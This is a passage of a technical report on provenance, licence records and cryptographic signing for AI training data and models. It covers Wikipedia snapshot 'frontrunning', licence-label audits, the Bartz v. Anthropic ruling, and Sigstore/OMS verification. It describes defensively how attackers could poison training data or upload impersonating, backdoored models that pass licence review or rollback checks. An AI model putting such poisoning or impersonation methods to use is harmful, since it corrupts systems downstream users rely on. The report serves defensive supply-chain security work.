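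Publishers still release datasets as lists of links. *Theia* (2026) describes a project that took 100,000 pictures from Incidents1M, a list of links to photographs of disasters and accidents. Whenever a link was dead, the download program tried another from the 1.7 million remaining. It checked that each file was complete and was not an error page, but this check would accept a valid picture from a domain's new owner. Another team that followed the same procedure a year later would also get different pictures under the same dataset name. A provenance record for such a project should list the links that worked, the download dates and a digest of every image received. This identifies what the project trained on, even if nobody can show that it matches what the publisher saw.

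### Data that keeps changing

Wikipedia is a common source of training text, and anyone can edit it. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but model developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, and a bad edit that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for deliberately timing a malicious edit so that a snapshot captures it.

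In 2022 the English Wikipedia took snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, going through the articles in a fixed order. Researchers used earlier snapshots to predict, usually to within about half an hour, when an article's turn would come. They combined this with 18 months of data on how fast editors undid bad edits, and estimated that an attacker could have got malicious text into 6.5% of articles. For other languages the median was 8.2% and the highest figure 25.3%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expect edit limits and account blocks to keep a real attacker well below these rates. But poisoning attacks have worked with far smaller fractions.

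Digests don't protect against frontrunning, because the official snapshot contains the malicious text and its digest is correct. Wikipedia could reduce the risk before publication by visiting articles in random order, or by holding each snapshot back and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. If a provenance record includes every article's revision number, users can address the remaining bad edits by looking up which revisions editors later reversed and removing them.

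Other data has no fixed snapshots. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest that search logs, which grow with every query, may need a more specialised approach than a dataset released in versions. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), which defines a widely used format for describing datasets, lets a publisher mark a dataset as live and leave out the checksum of any file that will still change. Its example is a dataset of share prices with one file per year, where the files for past years have checksums and the current year's file does not. If the publisher used one file per day instead, each file could have a checksum as soon as its day ended.

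The specification also advises publishers not to change the version number when they only add new data. This is convenient for software that reads the files, but two users of "version 2.0" may have trained on different data as a result. A company that trains on live data should save a copy on the day it starts, compute the copy's digest, and put the date and digest in its own record.

### Formats that can carry the fields

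SPDX, a Linux Foundation standard for bills of materials, is divided into profiles, including one for AI models and one for datasets. The Build profile, which comes from ordinary software, also suits a training run because it records the parameters, the start and end times, the computing environment and a digest of the configuration. Very little of this is compulsory. SPDX's *Dataset* sets only two conditions for conforming to the dataset profile, both about licences, so a publisher can conform without explaining how the data was collected or cleaned. Even a model's type and limitations are optional, according to ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, a guide to the AI profile.

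CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, has covered machine learning since 2023 under the name ML-BOM. A model's entry can hold digests, a model card and links to the training datasets. Its "pedigree" field, which describes the model's ancestors and the changes made to them, is a good place to record fine-tuning and quantisation. As with SPDX, the publisher decides how much to fill in.

Croissant covers only datasets, but in more depth. Version 1.1, released in January 2026, adopts the PROV model, so a publisher can now record how a dataset, a file or a single record was derived from its sources and who was responsible for each step (MLCommons, 2026). MLCommons counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant descriptions. This is weak evidence of how many have detailed provenance records, because only basic fields such as name, creator, licence and publication date are required, and a hub can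 generate a description from existing documentation.

The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, wrote a separate standard for data of all kinds. OASIS (2025), a standards organisation, set up a committee to develop it further, with backing from IBM, Microsoft and others. According to OASIS's *Call for Participation*, the standard will provide labels for databases, tables and columns. That would help a bank track where its customer data goes, but it is too coarse to identify one poisoned row. The standard is also unfinished. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) set a deadline of 12 June 2026 for comments on a first committee draft.

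Governments have begun to set out what they expect in an AI BOM. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) traces the idea to 2023, when the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote that software bills of materials should cover AI models and the data they depend on. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum elements. These add to the elements that apply to all software, which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated that July.

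The G7 list covers most of the fields in the two tables above. For a dataset, it includes the digest, origin, collection methods, processing and labelling steps, and the method used to generate any synthetic data. For a model, it includes the digest, the training techniques and every company involved in pre-training or fine-tuning. It also distinguishes the author of the bill of materials from the producer of the model. Authors who lack access to a model file should mark its digest as unknown.

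It lacks a version and date for datasets, though it includes both for models. It also has no separate field for the base model, which goes into a general description where software would have trouble finding it. The dataset digest covers "the dataset file", which doesn't suit a dataset split across a thousand files or distributed as a list of links. It doesn't cover custody at all.

No single format covers the whole record. The complaints company could describe its dataset in Croissant and its model and software in SPDX or CycloneDX, and use digests to link the two descriptions. It would have to add the custody history itself.

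### The EU's summary of training content

Provenance records for large pretrained models most often lack information about the training data, which many developers prefer to keep secret. The EU's AI Act requires anyone who has put a new general-purpose model on the EU market since 2 August 2025 to publish a summary of the content used to train it. Providers of older models have until August 2027. Open-weight models are not exempt, so a company that downloads a recent one should be able to find its summary.

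The European Commission published a template for these summaries in July 2025. The provider names the large public datasets it used, says whether it licensed private data, and gives the names of its web crawlers and the period when they ran. It also states whether it trained on users' data or synthetic data, and which models generated any synthetic data. Model cards often omit these details, and the law doesn't require the cards to be complete.

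However, the summary is coarse. The provider gives the amount of text in one of three bands, and the middle band runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens. For scraped websites, the provider lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, but a small company only has to list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The template doesn't require digests, a list of individual web pages or the proportions between sources.

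The Commission designed the summary mainly for copyright holders and others who want to know whether a model used their material. It can also help a company that hears of a poisoned public dataset check whether its base model might be affected. But if an attacker bought a few small expired domains, those domains would probably fall below the cut-off for the list. The summary also lacks digests, so nobody could tell from it whether the trainer downloaded a page before or after the attacker changed it.

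## What a licence record should contain, and whether it helps security

Copyright gives the author of a text, image or program the exclusive right to copy it. A licence is the author's permission for other people to copy it, usually on conditions. A licence record therefore needs both the terms and evidence that whoever granted them had the right to do so.

Most licences for datasets and models belong to one of four families. Permissive licences, such as MIT, Apache 2.0 and CC BY, allow almost any use as long as anyone who passes the work on keeps its notices. Share-alike licences such as CC BY-SA, and copyleft licences such as the GPL, also require anyone who publishes an adaptation to use the same terms. Non-commercial licences forbid business use. Some newer licences written for AI models allow most uses but forbid particular ones, such as surveillance.

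For the imaginary dataset of bank complaints, a full licence record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Licence | CC-BY-4.0, with the full text in the repository |
| Rights holders | The customers who wrote the complaints, the regulator that compiled them, and the publisher, for the labels |
| Grantor and date | The publisher, on 11 May 2026. The labelling contractor had signed over its rights on 2 April |
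| Training | Allowed |
| Redistribution | Allowed, with credit |
| Commercial use | Allowed |
| Use of outputs | No limits on what people do with the output of a model trained on the dataset |
| Required notices | Credit to the publisher and the regulator, and a link to the licence |
| Terms inherited from inputs | The regulator's terms of use permit reuse with credit (copy saved on 3 March 2026) |
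| How the publisher got its copy | Downloaded from the regulator's public website on 3 March 2026 |

There are three rights holders because a dataset usually contains several people's work. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a dataset for testing reading comprehension. Its makers took passages from Wikipedia and hired workers to write more than 100,000 questions about them. They could license the questions as their own, but not the passages. Similarly, the publisher of the complaints dataset owns the labels at most, and depends on the regulator's terms for the rest.

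The record needs a dated copy of the terms because publishers change them. Mahari and colleagues mention an MPT language model whose licence changed after its release. A company that downloaded the model before the change would want proof of the terms it had agreed to.

Scope has four rows because a licence can allow one use and forbid another. A company might be free to train on a dataset but not to send a copy to its contractor. Limits on outputs matter most for synthetic data. About 12% of the datasets that Mahari and colleagues examined had annotations from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's terms barred customers from using outputs to develop competing models. Those terms are a contract with the customer, so it is unclear whether they bind someone else who later downloads the dataset. The developers of WizardCoder, a code-writing model from 2023, trained on such data and released the model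 for commercial use anyway.

### Declared and concluded licences

The licence that a publisher declares is not always the one that applies, so the SPDX standard for bills of materials has separate fields for the declared and concluded licences. SPDX's *Object Property* definitions require the declared licence to come from the artefact's own authors, which excludes a label that somebody else added on a hub. SPDX defines the concluded licence as the one that the person preparing the record decides, "based on the evidence, actually applies". If the two differ, the preparer should explain why in writing.

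An auditor's comment in the SPDX Wiki's *Talk:General Meeting/License Field Discussion* describes a common reason that a package's declared licence differs from the licences found in an audit. The package has a non-copyleft licence but includes source code from a copyleft package. The auditor needs somewhere to record this without changing the declared licence.

Reviewers also need a way to record that they don't know. In SPDX, NONE means the reviewer looked and found no licence information, and NOASSERTION means the reviewer did not look, could not decide or chose not to answer. In OMG's *System Package Data Exchange (SPDX), v3.0*, a beta text of the standard, NOASSERTION is a "known unknown", while a missing field supports no conclusion.

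Researchers disagree about what to conclude when nobody has declared a licence. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, hold that the rights holder keeps full copyright, so a downloader has no permission. Mahari and colleagues argue that the creator has imposed no conditions, and that developers can often treat the dataset as open to commercial use, depending on the country and how much risk they will accept. The stricter reading is safer for a buyer, because copyright applies automatically and an absence of conditions isn't a permission. A company that prefers the looser reading should record that choice and whose advice it followed.

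### One restricted source in a merged dataset

Suppose the complaints company wants more training data and combines three datasets:

| Source | Records | Declared licence | Can a business use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to banks | 40,000 | CC BY 4.0 | Yes, with credit |
| Complaints to phone companies | 8,000 | MIT | Yes, if it keeps the notice |
| Posts from a consumer forum | 2,000 | CC BY-NC 4.0 | No |
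| Merged dataset | 50,000 | None yet | No |

Only 4% of the records prohibit commercial use, but the restriction applies to the whole merged dataset. Mahari and colleagues apply the same rule when a dataset has several licences. They take the strictest term on each of three points: whether commercial use is allowed, whether users must give credit, and whether adaptations must keep the same licence (share-alike). The merged dataset therefore prohibits commercial use and requires credit, but has no share-alike term.

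SPDX has a notation for such combinations, in which the merged file would be labelled "CC-BY-4.0 AND MIT AND CC-BY-NC-4.0". AND means that the user must comply with all three licences, while OR would let the user pick one and so avoid the non-commercial term.

If the provenance record identifies the source of each entry in the dataset, the company can delete the 2,000 forum posts and use the other 48,000 entries. Once it has trained a model on all 50,000, deleting the posts no longer solves the problem. It is unsettled whether a model counts as an adaptation of its training data, so the company would have to either pay to retrain the model or accept a legal risk it can't measure.

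Sometimes no combined licence is possible. If one source is under CC BY-SA and another under CC BY-NC-SA, each requires adaptations to carry its own terms, but the first permits commercial use and the second forbids it. Applying the stricter terms would break the first licence. According to Mahari and colleagues, people who repackage datasets often run into conflicting share-alike terms and apply a different licence instead.

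According to a dataset notice in the licence database of AboutCode, an open-source project, the dataset's maintainers limited all of it to research and non-commercial use because it combined CC0 and MIT material with public datasets that had no explicit licence. This restriction doesn't resolve the missing licences. If the maintainers had no right to redistribute the unlicensed portions, they had no right to give them to researchers either. A reviewer should record NOASSERTION as the concluded licence for those portions and look for their owners.

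### How often the labels are wrong

The answer depends on what counts as wrong, and the main audits each used a different test.

Mahari and colleagues, a group of lawyers and machine-learning researchers, examined 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections used for fine-tuning. For each dataset, they gathered every licence mentioned on GitHub, Hugging Face and the Papers with Code index, and in the accompanying paper. They then looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself rather than to the code released with it, and sorted the datasets into four categories: commercial use allowed, non-commercial, academic only, and unspecified. They counted a site as wrong when its category for a dataset differed from theirs.

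By that test, Hugging Face's licence labels matched the annotators' on only 35% of the datasets, GitHub's on 43% and Papers with Code's on 54%. Most of the mismatches came from missing labels. Hugging Face listed no licence for 1,289 of the datasets, and the annotators found one for 894 of those by reading the paper or the repository. So a reviewer who finds a blank licence field has a good chance of filling it in.

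The study also reports that the sites' labels were too permissive for 29% of datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. These figures include datasets with no label for which the annotators found a restrictive licence. A buyer is probably more interested in how often a label that permits commercial use is correct. Hugging Face marked 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use. The annotators agreed about 176 of them (38%), found no licence for 164, and found a restriction on the other 122.

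That last figure is a little harsh, because the annotators counted OpenAI's terms as a non-commercial licence even though those terms may not bind third parties. It also describes the hub in 2023. The researchers attributed many of the errors to contributors who mistook the licence on a repository's code for the licence on its data, and nothing prevents that mistake today. *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and Chen, 2024) is the journal version of the study.

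*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether permissive labels have the paperwork to support them. The study started with the 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025 and kept those with at least one "like". It traced each model back to the datasets listed on its page and forward to GitHub applications whose Python code loaded it, which produced 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application. The team then examined every artefact in the 28,724 chains where the dataset, model and application all had an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD label.

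An artefact failed if its repository lacked either a copyright notice or the full text of the licence, with a 90% match counting as full. Nearly all the datasets and models failed:

| | Examined | Had the licence text | Had a copyright notice | Had both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

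Large organisations did no better. Of 462 artefacts from the fifteen most-followed verified organisations, seven passed. The most likely explanation is the design of GitHub and Hugging Face. GitHub users expect to see a licence file at the top of a repository, while Hugging Face users select a licence in the metadata and rarely add the file.

The team also checked whether the copyright notices of the few datasets and models that passed appeared further down the chain. The notice survived in 16 of 58 links from a dataset to a model, and in 121 of 2,104 links from a model to an application. The search required the same wording, so it would have missed a rephrased credit.

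A label can fail this audit and still be correct. The licences require anyone who redistributes a work to keep the licence text and notices, which they can't do if the publisher left them out. But an owner who tags a model "MIT" and forgets the licence file has made their intention fairly clear, and is unlikely to sue anyone for relying on it. The missing paperwork is more dangerous when the person who chose the label doesn't own the work, because it is hard to find out who does.

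*Don't Trust the Label*, published by the same team in July 2026, tracks whether licence terms survive from dataset to application. It sorts licences into categories and counts an error whenever a category present upstream is missing downstream. Of 232,270 chains, 62.3% included at least one artefact with no recognised licence. Where all three artefacts in a chain had one, permissive terms survived 95.1% of the time. Share-alike terms survived in 4.7% of cases (739 of 15,678).

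The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into numbers for search engines, is a typical case. It is labelled Apache 2.0, and 1,656 applications in the study use it. Its page lists 21 training datasets, of which nine have no declared licence and three have share-alike terms.

Jewitt and colleagues call this laundering, which goes further than their evidence. They compared labels, but a share-alike dataset binds a model only if the model counts as an adaptation of it, so many of the lost terms may never have applied to the model. Their result is still useful to a buyer, because it means that a buyer can learn almost nothing about the terms on a model's training data from the model's own label. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already found a similar problem at the next step, where 35.5% of the moves from model to application replaced restrictive terms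 with permissive ones. *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) concluded that a reviewer has to trace a dataset through every redistribution to judge its legal risk.

The unlicensed material is concentrated in relatively few datasets, which makes tracing on that scale more manageable. In the July study, a tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a definite licence had been trained on a dataset without one. ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled images, had been used to train 243 of the models, which were in turn used in 1,709 applications. A company that researched the terms of a few dozen such datasets and recorded its findings could reuse them in most of its later reviews.

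The audits cover only models whose publishers name their training data, and publishers do this for 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face. Nobody knows whether the rest are better or worse.

### Bartz v. Anthropic and the origin of a copy

The last row of the complaints dataset's licence record covers how the publisher got its copy. The same issue was central to a US lawsuit against the AI company Anthropic.

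In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated books from Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books, and from two much larger pirate libraries, Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror. From 2024 it also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept all the digital copies in a central library and trained its Claude models on selections from it. Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024.

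US law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup applied that test to each set of copies separately:

- Copying books to train the models was fair use, because the purpose was so different from that of the books.
- Scanning the purchased books was fair use, because each digital copy replaced a paper one and Anthropic did not share it.
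- Downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not fair use, even though Anthropic trained on some of them.

Anthropic had pirated some of the authors' books and later bought copies of them. Alsup wrote that a later purchase would not absolve the company of the earlier download, although it might affect the damages. Two copies of one book can therefore have different legal positions even if their digests match, and only a record of how the company obtained each copy can distinguish them.

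Withholding information also hurt Anthropic in court. It had resisted detailing which copies it used for which purposes, and it took back a spreadsheet showing the mix of data behind various models. Because Anthropic was the party asking for a ruling without trial, Alsup held the missing information against it. He also declined to rule on library copies that engineers had made for purposes other than training, because there was too little evidence about them.

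Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated 20 July, puts this at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books. The settlement covers books from the two larger libraries, not Books3. The copyright owners gave up claims over Anthropic's past copying of those books, but kept claims about what its models produce and about anything it did from 25 August 2025.

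The case isn't quite over. According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), two outside groups of lawyers appealed in August over their exclusion from the fees. A class member filed a third appeal on 31 August, objecting among other things to the size of the payments, and the court told her to refile it in the proper form. Even so, the first payments, about 70% of each award, were due to go out in the week of 23 November 2026, according to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

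The ruling is a limited precedent. It comes from one trial judge, and the settlement means no higher court will review the fair-use question in this case. Alsup doubted that anyone could justify downloading a pirated copy of a book that was on sale, but he didn't need to decide that, because Anthropic had kept its copies for other uses. A court might rule differently on someone who downloads a pirated book, trains on it and deletes it at once. Other US judges have reached different results on training itself. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, for example, the court rejected a fair-use defence from a company whose product competed with the source of its data.

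The origin of a copy also matters outside the United States. The EU has no general fair-use rule, but it has an exception for data mining, and Mahari and colleagues note that lawful access to the data is one of its conditions.

The complaints company downloads datasets, and each download makes a new copy. Books3 used to circulate under an MIT licence label, although the people who assembled it had no rights in the books. A company that trusted the label would have copied 196,640 pirated books onto its own servers. For every dataset, the complaints company should record where and when it got the copy, on what terms and for what purpose, and when it deleted it. It should also keep the receipt for any dataset it paid for.

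### Whether licence records defend against compromise

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends provenance records against poisoned data and also against data that the trainer had no right to use. If the same records serve both purposes, a licence review might keep out some attackers as well. The argument for this is a reconstruction, assembled from pieces in the licensing studies, none of which makes it in full:

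1. To review a licence properly, a buyer has to identify the upstream sources.
2. Once the buyer knows what the sources are, it can check them.
3. Impersonators, and people who repackage other people's work, fail such checks.

If all three premises hold, licence review keeps some compromised datasets and models out of the buyer's systems.

A buyer can identify the sources only if somebody has named them. Few models on Hugging Face list their training data, and only 29.6% name a base model. For the rest, the buyer would have to write to the publisher, and few buyers do that for a free download. Most people seem to copy the licence label without reading further. That would explain why three quarters of applications have their own licence paperwork in order but few preserve the notices of the models inside them.

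*Don't Trust the Label* suggests treating undeclared training data as a warning sign in itself, and investigating whenever the licences of a model and its datasets conflict. That is good legal advice, but as a way of finding attackers it raises too many false alarms. Even if every malicious model lacked its licence text, the missing text would multiply the odds that a model is malicious by only 1/0.958, or about 1.04, because about 95.8% of permissively labelled models lack it too. A reviewer who investigated every such model would spend nearly all their time on harmless ones.

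Rarer mismatches should be more informative. For example, the copyright notice may name one organisation while the uploading account belongs to another. A copy may have a looser licence than the original, or the supposed rights holder may not list the upload on its own website. Harmless copies cause some of these mismatches too, but few enough that a reviewer could look into each one.

Knowing a file's source does not establish what the file contains. A licence identifies a work and its owner but rarely includes a digest. The complaints company might confirm that the regulator's terms allow reuse and still have a doctored copy of the complaints, because the terms are the same for the original and the doctored copy. The licence record therefore needs to include the digest of the file the reviewer examined, as the provenance record does.

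Impersonators often pass licence review as well, because an attacker who uploads an altered model can copy the licence file too. Reviewers would catch the attacker if they asked the real owner about the upload. In August 2023, for instance, a researcher set up Hugging Face accounts in the names of real organisations, and one email to an organisation's legal department might have exposed the account. But a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 already gives everyone permission, so the reviewer has no reason to contact the owner.

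This is also why a permissive label suits an attacker. Adding one takes no effort, and no hub checks that the uploader owns the work. Books3 kept its MIT label until a Danish rights group forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023, even though it contained recognisable books by well-known authors. A stranger's fine-tuned model would attract far less attention. An attacker who made the model doesn't have to lie, because the author of a malicious file can license it like any other.

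Poisoned data can also have a valid licence. Everyone who edits Wikipedia agrees to release their text under its share-alike licence, so an attacker who times a malicious edit to get into a snapshot has correctly licensed text they wrote. A dishonest labeller can likewise sign over the rights in a batch of flipped labels. Even a careful licence review would find nothing wrong in either case.

Supporters of the argument could answer that a contract gives the buyer more than a label does. A supplier can warrant that it has the rights to its data and promise to pay if that turns out to be untrue. Google Cloud has offered to cover customers' costs from certain claims over its AI models. The supplier also has to give a legal name and address to sign such a contract, which most impersonators would not want to do. This gives the buyer some protection, but it only compensates them afterwards, if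 the supplier is still solvent, and a promise about copyright doesn't cover a backdoor unless the contract says so. Most downloads come without this protection, because the MIT and Apache licences disclaim all warranties.

The better argument that these records help security is that they help companies respond after an attack. When the Danish group had Books3 withdrawn, any company that wanted to respond needed a list of its models trained on the dataset. A company that learns a dataset has been poisoned needs the same list. For The Pile, a large text collection with no declared licence on the hub, that list would include 2,139 applications in the July study alone. Compiling it requires lineage rather than licence terms. Lineage is tedious to record, but after a $1.5 billion settlement, a legal department may find it easier than a security team to get funding for the work.

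Licence review should therefore play a small part in a company's defences. It can expose a careless impersonator and produces an inventory that helps with recalls, but a company shouldn't count it as protection against poisoning or backdoors. We don't know how often it catches attackers, because the audits covered only labels and paperwork, not malicious files. Hugging Face could help answer this by comparing the licence details of the malicious models it has removed with those of harmless models uploaded in the same weeks.

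## How attestations are signed and checked

A provenance record or licence record is an ordinary document until somebody ties it to exact files and puts a name to it. To turn its provenance record into an attestation, the publisher of the complaints dataset takes seven steps, most of which software can do in a single command:

1. Hash every file. The program computes a digest of each file, including the labels, the licence and the documentation. It can split a very large file into portions and hash them in parallel.
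2. List the digests in a manifest, which pairs each file's path with its digest in a fixed order, so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
3. Name the dataset by digest. The digest of the manifest gives the whole collection one short name that other documents can cite.
4. Attach the claims. The provenance record goes into the same document as the digest.
5. Sign the document.
6. Log the signature in a public register. This step is optional.
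7. Distribute the signature as a separate file beside the dataset, so that the dataset's own format doesn't have to change.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) explains in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) why signing one manifest is better than signing each file separately. With separate signatures, a user has to fetch and check many signatures, and files from different releases can get mixed together. A manifest that lists each file also lets a user check only the files they need. For example, someone who downloads the safetensors copy of a model can ignore the pickle copy in the same repository.

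Leaving templates out of the manifest would allow attacks like the one on GGUF files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested a similar attack against the common practice of signing only the weights or the packaged program. Signing the whole release and checking it at the time of use would have prevented the attack.

### The in-toto statement

The signed document usually follows a format from in-toto, an open-source framework for recording who did what in a software supply chain. An in-toto statement has three main parts:

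| Part | What it holds | For the complaints dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The artefact's name and digest | "complaints 1.0", with its SHA-256 digest |
| Predicate type | A label that tells software what kind of claim follows | "Dataset provenance, version 1" |
| Predicate | The claim itself | The sources, the labelling job in April and the removal of 2,140 duplicates in May |

The signature covers all three parts, so nobody can take a good test report from one model and attach it to another. Different parties can also sign separate statements about the same digest. For example, a trainer might describe the training run, and a testing laboratory might add a benchmark score a year later.

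The best-known predicate for describing how something was made comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for securing software builds. SLSA provenance has two parts. The first defines the build by its type, parameters and input digests. The second identifies the platform that ran the build and gives the start and finish times. For a training run, the inputs would be the base model, datasets and training code, and the parameters would be the training settings.

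Each SLSA provenance statement covers one run. The provenance of a fine-tuned model can identify the base model by digest, but a user who wants to know how the base model was trained needs a second statement from whoever trained it.

SLSA has also drafted a predicate called *dependency provenance* for organisations that receive components. It records where the organisation got a component, which platform admitted it, and the results of any signature and policy checks. The complaints company could use it to document its decision to admit a dataset.

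### Short-lived keys and a public log

The traditional way to sign is with a private key that the owner keeps for years. Anyone who steals a copy can sign whatever they like until the owner notices and revokes the key. Sigstore, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), avoids this by using each key once. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process for models, which goes roughly like this:

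1. The signer logs in through an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and receives a token. An automated training job can have an identity of its own.
2. The signing software creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority issues a certificate that links the key to the identity and expires after about ten minutes.
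3. The software signs the statement and discards the private key.
4. It sends the signature and certificate to a public log, which returns a proof that it has recorded them.

Sigstore can only add entries to the log, which is a hash tree. Each entry is evidence that a signature was made while its short-lived certificate was valid, so a user can still check the signature years later.

The log also helps a company discover misuse of its name. If an insider signs a rogue model as the company, anyone can find the entry in the log. Someone has to look for it, though, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises signers to monitor the log for their own identity.

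A dishonest publisher could sign two versions of a model, log both, and send one only to a chosen victim. Both would pass the checks, although anyone who compared the log with the public release could notice the extra entry. Google's claim that the log makes it impossible to give different users different versions is therefore too strong.

Short-lived keys also move the risk to the signer's account, because a thief who takes over the login can get a valid certificate without stealing a key.

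### The checks a recipient makes

When the complaints company receives a signed artefact, it should make seven checks, in this order:

| Check | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|
| 1. Is there an attestation of the required type? | The publisher never signed, or somebody deleted the signature |
| 2. Does the signature match the statement and the key? | Somebody edited the statement after signing, or the file is damaged |
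| 3. Is the signer the one the company expects? | An impersonator signed, or the publisher has changed accounts |
| 4. If the signer used Sigstore, does the log confirm the signature and its date? | The signer bypassed the log, or used the key after the certificate expired |
| 5. Do the files match the digests, with none missing or added? | Somebody changed the files, or the download was incomplete |
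| 6. Is this the artefact and version the company asked for? | Somebody substituted an older release, or another model by the same signer |
| 7. Do the claims satisfy the company's acceptance policy? | The attestation is genuine, but the artefact is unsuitable |

The third check is easy to neglect. An attacker can sign an altered model with an ordinary Google account, and the result will pass the first, second, fourth and fifth checks. Sigstore's software therefore has no default setting for verification and requires users to supply the identity they expect.

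The company should get that identity from somewhere other than the repository. IBM's card for a set of small add-on models, *granitelib core r1.0*, gives the signing identity as an IBM email address. This helps, but an impersonator who copied the card could replace the address with their own. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the certificate from the same service that supplies the models. An attacker who controlled the service could replace both, so a careful user would save the certificate once and compare it with later copies.

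The sixth check is needed because an old signature stays valid. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that an attacker who controls the storage can swap in an earlier release that has a known flaw but is signed by the right publisher. Kliukovkin recommends checking the model's name and version as well as the signer. A company that knows the digest it wants can require that digest instead.

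KServe, a widely used program for running models on clusters of machines, often downloads a model each time it starts a new copy. It does this after the cluster has finished its own security checks, then runs the model without verifying it. Kliukovkin, a KServe contributor, has proposed checking the model's digest and signature at download. In strict mode, the model does not start if any check fails, the signature is missing, or the checking program crashes. A missing signature must block the model because someone who can replace a model in storage can also delete its signature. Strict mode lets an attacker stop the model from starting by damaging a file, but Kliukovkin considers that better than running an altered model. A second mode only gives a warning, which can help a company prepare for strict mode but does not stop an altered model from running.

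Checking a file's digest can add very little time if the program computes it during the download. In Kliukovkin's test with 140 gigabytes of data, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights, a plain download took 37 minutes. Computing the digest during the download added less than 0.1% to that time, while computing it afterwards added 53% because the program had to read the whole file from disk again. Checking a signature takes extra time, which Kliukovkin did not measure, but it doesn't grow with the size of the model.

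CoSAI recommends checking a model immediately after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory. The second check detects changes made to the file on the company's own disk in between.

### OpenSSF Model Signing

OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025, after a year of work with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the signature format, OMS, as a list of every file in a release with its digest, and a signature over the whole list. The list is an in-toto statement, and the signature goes in a separate file. OMS works with any model format, and one signature can cover the weights, configuration files and tokenizer (which splits text into tokens).

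OMS accepts several kinds of key:

- A Sigstore identity, which is the default. A company that doesn't want its signing activity in a public log can run its own copy of Sigstore.
- A plain pair of keys, with no certificate. The recipient needs a trustworthy way to get the public key.
- A certificate, either from a certificate authority or made by the signer. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* warns that many organisations' security policies discourage the second kind.
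- A key held in a hardware device, so that the signer can use it without copying it onto a computer.

OMS mostly proves integrity. Its designers plan to add model cards, training data sources and other claims to the signed statement, but Sigstore still described this as future work in version 1.1.1 (October 2025). A publisher who wants to attest to a model's provenance therefore needs a second statement, such as SLSA provenance. An OMS signature on a fine-tuned model covers the new files and does not by itself link them to the base model.

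NVIDIA was the first large adopter. Since March 2025 it has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue. IBM followed with its Granite 4.0 language models. *IBM Granite 4.0* (Soule and Bergmann) reports that every released checkpoint comes with a signature file. IBM's *Granite* page still advertises signing for version 4.2. Google's Kaggle hub has tested automatic signing in a prototype.

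Fewer people seem to check signatures than create them. Kliukovkin wrote in July 2026 that publishers had begun to sign in earnest, but that checking signatures at download was still manual. Red Hat ships a tool that can check models on a cluster, but only those an administrator has configured it to check. An unchecked signature doesn't protect users, though it may help investigators later.

### Signing datasets

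It is unclear whether OMS covers datasets. Maruseac and colleagues list datasets among the files that one signature can cover. But *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) had described dataset signatures as a later step, and in September 2025 CoSAI still wrote that the approach would extend to datasets "once the software components are in place".

In practice the software hashes whatever files are in a folder, so the publisher of the complaints dataset could sign it today. But OMS has no features designed for datasets, such as fields for sources and labellers.

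*Sentry*, a research system from 2025, uses Sigstore's format to authenticate datasets as well as models. Sharif proposes signed attestations for training data and weights in an Internet-Draft, but anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and this one is not a standard.

C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, has more to offer here. It began as a way to attach signed histories, called Content Credentials, to photographs and videos. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* adapts them to datasets:

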